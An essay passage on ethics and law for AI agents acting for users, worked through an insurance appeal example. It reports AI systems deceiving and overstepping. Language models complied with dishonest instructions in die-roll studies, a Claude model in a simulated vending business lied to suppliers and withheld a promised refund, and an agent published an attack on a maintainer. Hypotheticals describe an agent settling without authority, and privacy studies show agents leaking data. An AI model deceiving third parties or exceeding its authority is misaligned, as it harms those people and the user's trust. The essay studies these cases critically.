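### What lawyers owe courts and opponents

Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer's duties depend on whom she is addressing. She may not make a false statement of fact or law to a court or offer evidence that she knows is false. She must tell the judge about controlling legal authority against her client if the other side misses it. If the other side isn't at the hearing, she must give the judge all the material facts, including those that hurt her client's case.

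The lawyer owes other people less candor. She may not make false statements of material fact to them, and under the official commentary a half-truth can count as one. But she generally needn't volunteer facts that hurt her client, and statements about what a client would accept in a settlement ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact under the commentary. She may make a weak argument, but not a frivolous one.

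*Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, a 1962 Minnesota case, shows how harsh these rules can be. After a car crash, the defence's doctor found that Spaulding, who had been injured, had an aneurysm he didn't know about. The defence said nothing and settled for $6,500. The state's supreme court held that the rules had not required the defence to tell him. It still upheld the cancellation of the settlement, because he had been a minor and a judge had approved the deal without knowing about the aneurysm. Today's Model Rules allow a lawyer to reveal a client's secret to prevent a death, but don't require it. Few people would keep that secret in private life, and an agent shouldn't keep it just because a lawyer could.

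### An insurer is not a court

Partisanship does less damage in court than it would in Mara's letter, because other people in court are there to correct it and no one will question the letter. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court overturned a perjury conviction for an answer that was literally true but misleading, because the questioning lawyer should have followed it up.

| | Civil court | Insurer's internal appeal | Benefits office |
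|---|---|---|---|
| Who argues the other side | An opposing lawyer | The insurer's own staff and doctors | Usually nobody |
| Who decides | A judge with no stake in the result | The insurer, which saves money by refusing | An official who should pay what the law provides |
| What exposes false statements | Cross-examination, exchange of documents, perjury law | Requests for records, fraud checks | Checks against official records, penalties for fraud |
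| Who pays if a false claim succeeds | The other party | The insurer and eventually its policyholders | The public |

An insurer is a poor judge of claims because it has a financial interest in refusing them. KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* reports that executives from nearly every major American health insurer told Wall Street analysts this year that using AI in coverage decisions would save them money, and that insurers face class actions accusing them of using it to wrongly withhold treatment. Mara's agent has good reason to argue only her side, since the insurer can defend its own. Many American policyholders can also take a refusal to an independent reviewer, who may correct the insurer's mistakes. None of this excuses false statements of fact, which aren't allowed even in court, where they are easier to catch.

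Applying for benefits is like a hearing that the other side doesn't attend. If Mara applied for housing benefit, the official would have no lawyer to uncover her second income, and the public would pay. Her agent should therefore disclose every fact that the rules make relevant, but it can still argue for the reading of those rules that favours her most. This duty is stricter than the one it owes the insurer because the office is supposed to be working out what she is owed, though it may seem unfair to hold a poor claimant to a higher standard than a policyholder.

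Lying to an insurer also harms other claimants, even if the insurer refuses valid claims and, as some people will say, deserves to be lied to. When an insurer discovers exaggerated claims, it demands more documents from everybody. Mara lost her $1,400 because of such a demand.

### Developers' rules on honesty to outsiders

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, including through white lies or true statements that create false impressions. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. The standards the constitution takes from good professional work include not deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. Persuasive writing and arguing a side don't count as lying when the user has asked for them, because Claude isn't sincerely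 asserting what it writes.

Because of that exception, it matters who sends the letter. If Mara asks for a persuasive draft and sends it herself, the sincere assertions in it are hers, and how far Claude may help with a false one depends more on Anthropic's rules on avoiding harm than on its rules on honesty. If the agent sends the letter or phones the insurer, it is making the assertions itself, to someone who never agreed to an exercise in persuasion. A false claim deceives the insurer's reviewer equally either way, so an agent that refused to say "eight" on the phone but typed it into a draft would be protecting its own record of honesty more than the reviewer.

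The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec word their main rule against lying as a rule about what the assistant tells the user. They say less about the people the user corresponds with, who have to rely more on the rules against helping with fraud and other illegal conduct. Those rules would cover a false pain score on an insurance claim, but might not cover a misleading letter that is legal.

### Do people cheat more through an agent?

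People who would hesitate to report a false number themselves may find it easier to let an agent do it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, participants privately saw the result of a die roll and reported it, ten times. They earned one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by overstating their rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how participants instructed it.

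| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest player's data to train it on | About half |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, people cheated most when they didn't have to tell the machine explicitly to cheat. A machine that only reports die rolls can raise profits only by misreporting them. Participants could easily work that out, but setting a dial toward profit let them avoid saying it.

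In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and the researchers gave them to other people and to language models. Both followed honest instructions in over 96% of cases. When the instructions called for full dishonesty, human agents complied 42% of the time in the die-roll task and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. The researchers think the models complied more because cheating places no moral burden on them. Lawyers do seem to bear such a burden. Markovits's *Legal Ethics from the Lawyer's Point of View* treats partisanship as a problem for the lawyer's own integrity, as well as for the people she defeats. A user who replaces a reluctant human helper with software no longer meets that resistance.

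The most effective safeguard was a user instruction that explicitly forbade cheating in that task. Its use is limited because the person who would have to write it is the one tempted to cheat. The stakes were also only a few cents, and nobody in particular lost anything. Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. In an earlier study, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, delegating made participants more cooperative in a game where a group has to pay into a common fund to avoid a shared loss. The same paper cites research by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. Claimants may therefore lie more to an insurer that replaces its claims staff with software.

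The models in Köbis and colleagues' studies, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but newer ones can deceive too. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that it was more willing than earlier models to deceive other participants when explicitly told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. The customers and suppliers weren't real, and the model may have detected this. Still, an angry policyholder could easily type a similar instruction, such as "get my claim paid, whatever it takes".

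Both results suggest that an agent should turn a broad goal back into explicit choices. Mara's agent could list the factual claims in the appeal and ask her to confirm each one before sending it. She would then have to choose the number eight herself, and most participants who had to report each roll themselves told the truth.

### Must the agent say that it is an AI?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The rule seems to cover an agent that phones or chats with an insurance clerk, since she is a person dealing directly with it, but not a letter that Mara reads, approves and sends as her own. American state laws mostly regulate AI that deals with consumers, and the two below were not written with a consumer's own agent in mind.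 Since 2019, California has banned bots that hide what they are in order to deceive people into a purchase or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI when a consumer clearly asks.

The moral case for disclosure is strongest in live conversation. A clerk who thinks she is talking to Mara may apologise to her, or ask what the physiotherapist said and assume the answer is something Mara remembers. The clerk may also accept an offer that Mara has never seen. In the opinion piece *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) say other parties should be able to tell which agent is acting, for whom, and what it has authority to do. On a phone call, one sentence would be enough: "I'm an AI system calling for Mara, and I can't accept a settlement without asking her."

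One argument against disclosure is that staff may take an appeal less seriously if they know software wrote it, which could hurt the people who most need the help, such as those who find writing difficult. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the agent pretending to be Mara in a conversation, because the clerk has her own interest in knowing whom she is talking to. In a letter that Mara has checked and signed, the clerk loses very little if nobody mentions the software. People don't usually announce that a friend helped them with a letter. But if the insurer asks whether Mara used AI, the agent must not write that she didn't.

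### What the agent may reveal about Mara

To prove that Mara went to physiotherapy, her agent may search her calendar, which also shows a job interview. If her insurance comes through her employer, she has good reason to keep the interview out of the appeal. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy in Context* (2010), explains why attaching the whole calendar would be wrong even though Mara gave the agent access to it. The theory defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting it came from, rather than as secrecy. Five things describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. Physiotherapy dates may go from Mara to her insurer to decide her claim, but sending the job interview as well would break the norm, even if only the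 type of information differs.

The theory also helps determine what the agent may withhold. The insurer is entitled to know whether she did six weeks of physiotherapy, because its decision depends on that, so her agent can't hide two missing weeks by calling them private. The agent can leave out the interview without deceiving anyone, because the insurer isn't entitled to know about it.

Tests suggest that agents are better at recognizing such norms than at following them. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao and colleagues gave models access to a user's private records and tasks such as writing an email. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy, although the models did much better when asked directly whether a disclosure was acceptable. In *CIMemories* (2025), Mireshghallah and colleagues gave newer models invented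 users with more than 100 personal details each. GPT-5 inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the details after one task but 9.6% after 40, and the rate rose to about 25% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. Models that revealed fewer details often did so by omitting some that the task needed. The cumulative rate is the most worrying figure for Mara because an agent that handles all her paperwork has many chances to reveal something it shouldn't.

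### AI-drafted appeals in large numbers

A long, overstated appeal from one policyholder is a nuisance, but many people now send them. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for a surge in demand on a public service. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves. The evidence doesn't yet include agents that navigate government websites on their own.

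Other accounts describe the same thing from inside the offices. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) reports that a representative of council lawyers told the Guardian that complaints to local authorities in Britain were once about two pages long, and most are now around ten times that length. Applications for interim relief, an emergency order for dismissed workers, used to total about 20 a year across the country and now reach roughly 20 a month at each regional tribunal office. IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* also describes a health service employee whose chatbot wrote a 282-page claim with 67 allegations. He told the judge he meant to rely on about a tenth of them but couldn't say which.

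South Africa's National Financial Ombud, which handles complaints about insurers, receives 150-page complaints that cite invented cases, and the companies use AI to write their replies (The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*). Asked how often AI had improved a complainant's chances, its head said, "None, as far as I am aware" (iAfrica's *South Africa's Financial Ombudsman Warns Against AI-Generated Complaints Filled With False Citations*). This is her impression, not a count, and she may not notice AI-assisted complaints that are short and correct.

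It is hard to say how much of the increase AI has caused. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claims, and some of the surges they plotted began before ChatGPT existed. British employment judges call the evidence linking AI to complicated claims anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). The journalist Martin Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen British bodies that investigate complaints. The trend was clearly upward, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's part in it. The Financial Ombudsman Service expects 15% more complaints this year than it budgeted for, and names the cost of living as a cause alongside AI (LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*).

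The best data on outcomes come from American federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% afterwards. In a smaller sample, complaints whose style suggested AI drafting cited more law than the others. Courts dismissed 61.1% of these complaints, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and the plaintiffs who filed them were no more likely to win. These results suggest that a complaint can look like a lawyer's work without doing as well in court, but they don't show that AI made anyone's case worse, since people with weaker cases may be more likely to use it.

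### Fairer access or crowded offices

Many people welcome the extra appeals. Difficult procedures filter people by education, free time and stamina, which have little to do with whether an insurer owes them money. Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, cites a survey of more than 4,500 working-age Americans with private insurance, in which 21% said that they or a family member had been refused coverage in the past year, and only about half of those appealed. He puts the success rate of appeals at about 35% to over 80%, depending on the type of plan. People who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't, but some of those who gave up very likely deserved to win. Governments also sometimes rely on people giving up. Schmitz and colleagues note that the British benefits department bases its budgets on how many people have claimed in the past.

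Agents could change this. In *Rise of the Knowmebots*, Whitt (2025) wants ordinary people to have trusted personal agents that can question and contest decisions by institutions' AI systems. Some patients already have something close to this. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top* describes an eleven-page appeal that Donald Grant, a Californian with a damaged spinal cord, sent to UnitedHealthcare with help from an AI-assisted appeals service. In it, Grant asserted three rights that few patients would have known they had: a 72-hour deadline for urgent decisions, a properly qualified reviewer, and access to his complete file.

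The other view starts with the official, whose time is limited. Each extra page from one person therefore delays somebody else, with no penalty for the sender. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* warns that a service under this pressure may slow down, collapse or find new ways to ration access. Governments had already added obstacles such as fees or limits on claims in 17% of Schmitz and colleagues' cases. These obstacles are quick to introduce, but they deter poor and less digitally skilled people most. The first people to use agents could then gain access and leave less of it for those who come later.

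Separating the number of appeals from their length resolves much of this conflict. The access argument supports more appeals by people with valid claims, and if an office can cope only because such people give up, it needs more staff or simpler rules. The argument does not support 200-page complaints, which seem to help hardly anyone, including the people who send them. The British information regulator takes a similar position. Under its guidance, announced in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (ICO, 2026), authorities should still treat an AI-drafted request as a request. Lawyers who have read the guidance say that officials should help people narrow their requests.

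An agent's developer bears a special responsibility for the length of what the agent writes. For one person considering a 20-page complaint, the possibility that everyone will do the same is hypothetical, but a developer that trains its agent to include every possible argument can expect a great many users to send one. Mara's appeal needs the doctor's note, the clinic's records and perhaps five sentences. Her agent should also refuse to pad the letter in the hope that the insurer will pay just to end the dispute, because the next policyholder's claim would wait while someone read it.

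Agents may also widen the gap between users. The most capable ones cost money, as Schmitz and colleagues point out, and in Cohen-Sasson's data the rise in self-representation wasn't concentrated in the groups with the least money. If two policyholders have equally good claims and the one with the better agent wins more often, the procedure is unfair to the other. It was already unfair when only one of them could afford a lawyer, and the gap between a free agent and an expensive one may be smaller than the gap between an unaided person and a lawyer. Inequality matters more where people compete for something scarce, such as a place on a housing list, because one applicant's better letter can keep another from getting a home, even if both letters are honest.

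Institutions can reduce this advantage by changing how they ask for information. If Mara's insurer replaced its open text box with a form that asked for the date of each session and a copy of the doctor's note, an expensive agent could do little more for her than a free one.

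## Who answers for what the agent does

A short, honest and well-documented appeal still fails if it arrives too late. Suppose the insurer dated its letter 1 June and gave Mara 180 days, so her deadline is 28 November. Her agent misreads the number as 280 and tells her she has until 8 March. She waits for the clinic's records, and the agent files the appeal on 18 December. The insurer rejects it without reading the doctor's note because it is 20 days late.

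"Responsible" has several meanings here, and different parties can be responsible in different senses. Someone is causally responsible if things would have gone differently without what she did. Mara's decision to wait for the clinic helped cause the missed deadline, though she did nothing wrong by waiting. Blame requires fault, meaning that the person knew or should have known better, could have acted differently, and has no good excuse. Liability is an obligation to pay, and the law sometimes imposes it without fault, as when a delivery company has to pay for damage caused by a driver it chose and trained carefully. Someone can also have a duty to explain and repair without being to blame. If a parcel disappears, the shop that sent it should find out what happened and tell the customer, even if the courier lost it.

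The agent helped cause the loss, but it is poorly suited to answer for it. It has no money to pay compensation, and if Mara asks why it wrote 280, it will give a plausible explanation that may have little to do with what happened inside the model.

### What each party could have known and done

Mara could have opened the letter and checked the date in a minute, which would have been sensible with $1,400 at stake. But 280 days was plausible enough that she had no reason to look. She is slightly at fault if the agent showed her the insurer's sentence and she ignored it, but hardly at all if it just put 8 March in her calendar and told her there was nothing more to do.

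The developer never saw the letter, but it could have found out how often its agents misread deadlines. It could also have added a simple check that every number in a summary appears in the original. That check would have caught the mistake if 280 appears nowhere in the insurer's letter. A developer that skipped it deserves most of the blame. It has a much better excuse if it tested the agent on thousands of letters and built in the check, but the agent still misread a smudged scan in which the 1 looked like a 2.

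The insurer wrote a clear letter and couldn't have known that Mara's agent would misread it. It could have given the deadline as a date instead of a number of days, which would help human readers too. But the insurer would share the blame if the agent had written in September that Mara would appeal "before the deadline in March" and a clerk had read this and said nothing, because the clerk could have prevented the loss with one sentence.

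Mara lost only a chance at $1,400, because the appeal might have failed anyway. At the success rates Unell gives for appeals, that chance was worth roughly $490 to $1,120.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is responsible for mistakes like this one. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives.
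2. With ordinary machines, someone has this control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and an operator who follows the manual can predict what it will do.
3. Learning machines change their own behaviour as they operate, and they learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict a particular mistake.
4. So nobody has enough control over some of what these machines do, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for it.
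5. People won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work. The gap will therefore widen.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Mara's agent fits the third premise less well, since a language model's training normally ends before she uses it. But Matthias also points out that nobody can inspect a neural network and see what it has learned, and that is true of her agent. Its developer couldn't have predicted that it would misread this letter.

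An obvious reply is that somebody chose to release the agent, knowing that it would sometimes make mistakes. Matthias grants that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling a machine without proper warnings, but calls this a different point. He also denies that statistics about a machine's reliability help, because they don't guarantee that it won't err. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a developer that knows its agent gets one deadline in 500 wrong can add a check without knowing which one. It controls how often the agent makes mistakes, even if it can't prevent each one. Still, if the developer took every reasonable precaution, it isn't to blame for what happened to Mara just because it chose to release the agent.

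Others reply that blame can be shared. The developer skipped a check, Mara didn't look at the letter, and the clerk kept quiet about March, and together these small faults may account for the whole loss. But if nobody was at fault, there is no blame to share. Sharing blame also requires someone to work out who did what, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that this gets harder as systems become more complex.

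The third reply is that a company can be liable without being to blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so his conclusion seems to rule out making anyone pay. Yet it can be fair to charge a company for a loss it couldn't have foreseen, if it profits from the activity and can spread the cost. Some American tax-preparation companies already promise to pay penalties caused by their software's calculation errors. If a developer promised to cover losses from missed deadlines, and its agents ruined one $1,400 appeal in every 10,000 that way, the promise would cost it an average of 14 cents per appeal. Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

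These replies still leave a small gap, because there may be nobody to blame when a careful developer's agent misreads a smudged scan. But blameless accidents happened long before AI, and Mara can still get her money and an explanation.

### How agency law would divide the loss

If Mara had hired a person to handle the appeal, the first question in agency law would be what that person had authority to do. Actual authority covers what Mara told the person to do and whatever the person could reasonably take her instructions to include. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who has permission to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery but spends $150. The agent may have to pay the extra $50.

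Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led the other side to believe. Suppose Mara registers her agent on the insurer's website as authorised to handle her claim, but privately tells it to ask her before settling. The agent accepts $700 without asking. It had no actual authority to settle, but if it were a human agent, the insurer could probably hold Mara to the settlement because the insurer had no way of knowing about the private limit. If the agent had merely announced that it acted for her, the insurer would have a weaker case, because apparent authority has to come from something the principal did. Riedl and Desai explain that without such rules, principals could keep the good bargains their agents made and disown the bad ones, so few people would want to deal with agents.

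American law also generally treats a principal as knowing what her agent knows, or has reason to know, about the matters the agent handles for her. The insurer told the agent 180 days, so Mara counts as knowing that, even though she heard 280. The rule makes little difference when the letter is also in her own inbox, but it would matter a great deal if the insurer wrote only to the agent.

This seems hard on Mara, but agency law balances it with a claim against the agent. A client who loses her case because her lawyer missed a deadline can sue the lawyer, though she usually has to show that she would otherwise have won. A human agent who settles without authority may have to compensate the principal, or the other side if the settlement doesn't bind the principal.

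Mara still bears her burdens under the arrangement, but she can't recover losses from the agent, because software can't compensate anyone. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that an AI system can't be a subagent of the company that provides it, because a subagent has to be personally liable to the principal. The paper also considers treating the company like an employer, who pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Courts decide whether an employee was acting in the course of work by asking about things like drunkenness and personal errands. These questions make little sense for software, so the paper finds it more natural to treat every malfunction as part of the job. The company would then be liable to Mara, unless its terms of service removed most of her claim.

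Riedl and Desai are more hopeful about existing safeguards in online shopping. If an agent buys the wrong thing, for example, the user's bank can often reverse the payment, but it can't undo a missed deadline.

### Is the agent just a tool?

The Ninth Circuit called the agent a tool when it decided who "accesses" a website in Amazon's case against Perplexity. That label avoids the puzzle about software having duties, but it doesn't protect Mara any better against the insurer. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a message counts as received once it reaches a system that the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody knows it has arrived.

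The tool view is fairly reasonable between Mara and the insurer, because she chose the agent and benefits from it, while the insurer had no say. It is much less convincing as a reason for her to bear the loss instead of the developer.

Matthias's account of ordinary tools shows why. A manual gives the operator control by telling her what the device will do. She is responsible if she burns her house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. An agent misreading a clear 180 as 280 is more like the exploding candle. Even if the developer warned users about mistakes, a general warning doesn't tell Mara which of the agent's hundred statements is wrong, so it passes the risk to her without the control. A note beside the date telling her to check it because the scan was poor would be different, because she could act on it.

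*Agents Aren't Agents* describes another way to shift the blame, in which a provider makes users approve what an agent has already done, so that a harmful result looks like the users' own decision. If Mara tapped "OK" under "Appeal due 8 March", that proves she saw the date, but not that she had any reason to doubt it.

Product liability law may not help her either. The European Union's revised directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and doesn't require proof of fault. But it covers injury, property damage and lost data, and Mara has lost a chance at an insurance payment.

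### Moffatt v. Air Canada

When an institution uses a chatbot to talk to its customers, the tool view favours the customers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned Jake Moffatt, who had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Its answer linked to a page that said the airline didn't accept such requests after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

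Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

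The decision has little authority as precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal scholars' mailing list, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial, but he expected many similar cases. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invent.

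Mara can't use Rivers's reasoning against her insurer, because it stated the deadline only once, and correctly. She can make a similar argument against the developer, because it offered her an agent to read letters and has little reason to object that she relied on the agent's reading.

The result should change if the insurer's chatbot gave Mara's agent the figure of 280. The insurer might reply that her agent had also read the letter, so under the notice rule Mara knew the correct number. If courts accepted this, institutions could escape responsibility for their chatbots whenever a customer's software had processed the small print. It seems better to hold the insurer to the later deadline, since it made both statements and could most easily have made them agree. A good agent would still have pointed out the contradiction.

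### False AI statements about people and firms

Courts disagree more about false statements that an AI company's own system makes about outsiders. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT told a user that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, the court held that OpenAI's warnings about errors kept reasonable readers from taking the claim as fact. It also found no negligence, after OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such mistakes.

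In May 2026, a Munich court took nearly the opposite view of warnings (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI Overviews had linked two publishers to subscription traps and fraud by mixing in information about unrelated companies. None of the cited pages made that connection. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that giving readers a chance to check a statement doesn't usually free anyone from liability for making it, and that an overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The same objection applies to a developer that sells an agent to spare people from reading and then blames them for not reading.

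The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement. The publishers couldn't have sued the linked websites, which had never made the accusation, so they would have lacked adequate protection without a claim against Google. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers this theory of liability more unusual than the falsehood. The order bans Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per breach, but it awards no damages. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

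Four days later, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries from operators like Google as the operators' own commercial communication, because users understand that the information comes from other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison, prefers this approach. But the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition rather than damage to reputation, so the two rulings don't directly contradict each other.

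Section 230, a US statute, protects online services from liability for what other people post. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that the statute doesn't protect a company whose program composes the false accusation itself. A lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault, may test such claims. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed to get the case dismissed in July. No court has found Google liable. Starbuck hopes to prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls his theory for proving it "sensational".

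A company's response to a complaint may matter more than its warnings. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that a company that doesn't act promptly after learning of a specific falsehood could be liable even under the demanding standard for public figures. In Munich, the publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, directed them to an online form, and asked for more information three weeks later. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still produced much the same text.

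A duty that starts only when someone complains works less well for agents than for search overviews. The publishers could find Google's overview by searching, but only Mara sees her agent's summary, and she discovers the mistake after the deadline has passed, so her complaint can protect the next user but not her. The Munich judges' other point, that Google could compare its overview with the source pages, applies even more strongly to an agent that has only one letter to check.

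### When a user says the agent misread the letter

The insurer shouldn't have to accept every late appeal from someone who blames her agent. The excuse is easy to invent, and accepting it every time would make deadlines optional for people with agents but not for people who misread their own letters. A fair rule would treat an agent's mistake like any other honest mistake. If the insurer would forgive a policyholder whose daughter had misread the date, it should forgive Mara for her agent's mistake.

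It should also consider whether the delay did any harm. Courts in many American states don't let an insurer refuse a claim because the loss was reported late unless the delay harmed the insurer. That rule is mainly about first reports, not appeals, but the reason behind it applies here. The scan, the treatment records and the policy are the same on 18 December as on 28 November. A housing office has a stronger reason to be strict if it has already given the flat to someone else.

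Mara should write to the insurer as soon as she discovers the mistake and attach the agent's message containing the wrong date. The insurer should then have someone with the power to make an exception decide her case and give her the reasons.

Other mistakes call for different treatment. If the agent listed the wrong physiotherapy dates, the insurer should let Mara correct them and may ask for proof, but it shouldn't call the error fraud without evidence that she meant to deceive. If the agent accepted $700 without her permission, she should be able to withdraw before the insurer has paid or otherwise relied on the settlement.

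### Records, confirmations and correction

Mara can't prove any of this without records, and the most useful ones are fairly simple.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The letter as the agent received it | Whether the scan was unclear or the agent misread a clear number |
| The message Mara saw, with its date | Whether the agent told her 280 and whether it expressed any doubt |
| The model version and its instructions | Whether other users had the same problem |
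| What Mara approved, in the words she saw | Whether she had a real chance to notice |
| Messages between the agent and the insurer | Whether the insurer could have spotted the mistake |

*Agents Aren't Agents* points out that without internal records, an outsider can't tell carelessness from recklessness or a deliberate trade-off. It also warns that companies facing liability may discard their logs. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and Rivers assumed that such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline. Courts could help remedy the problem by making the same assumption about a developer that can't produce its logs. Since these logs contain medical letters, Mara should have her own copy, and the developer should delete its copy once the time for disputes has passed.

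Records also have to identify who is responsible. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an opinion piece by the physician Adam Schiavi, describes an agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer, after he rejected its code. The agent's owner later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said it had acted with little oversight. Schiavi calls this kind of excuse "responsibility laundering". He wants every agent to have written limits and a named person who authorised those limits, can stop the agent, and remains answerable even if it exceeds them. That suits owners who let an agent publish without restrictions. But it would also make Mara answer for a reading error that better limits couldn't have prevented, so a consumer agent also needs a named contact at its developer.

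Confirming the deadline with the insurer could have prevented the loss. In June, the agent could have told the insurer that Mara planned to appeal and understood the deadline to be 8 March, and asked it to correct her if she was wrong. A clerk could have answered in a few seconds. If thousands of agents sent such messages, the insurer would save money by showing each deadline as a date on its website, where people and software could check it.

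After Mara reports the mistake, the developer should find out whether its agents have misread the same insurer's letters to other users. Some of those users may still have time to appeal. Neither Mara nor the insurer knows who they are, so the developer has to warn them.
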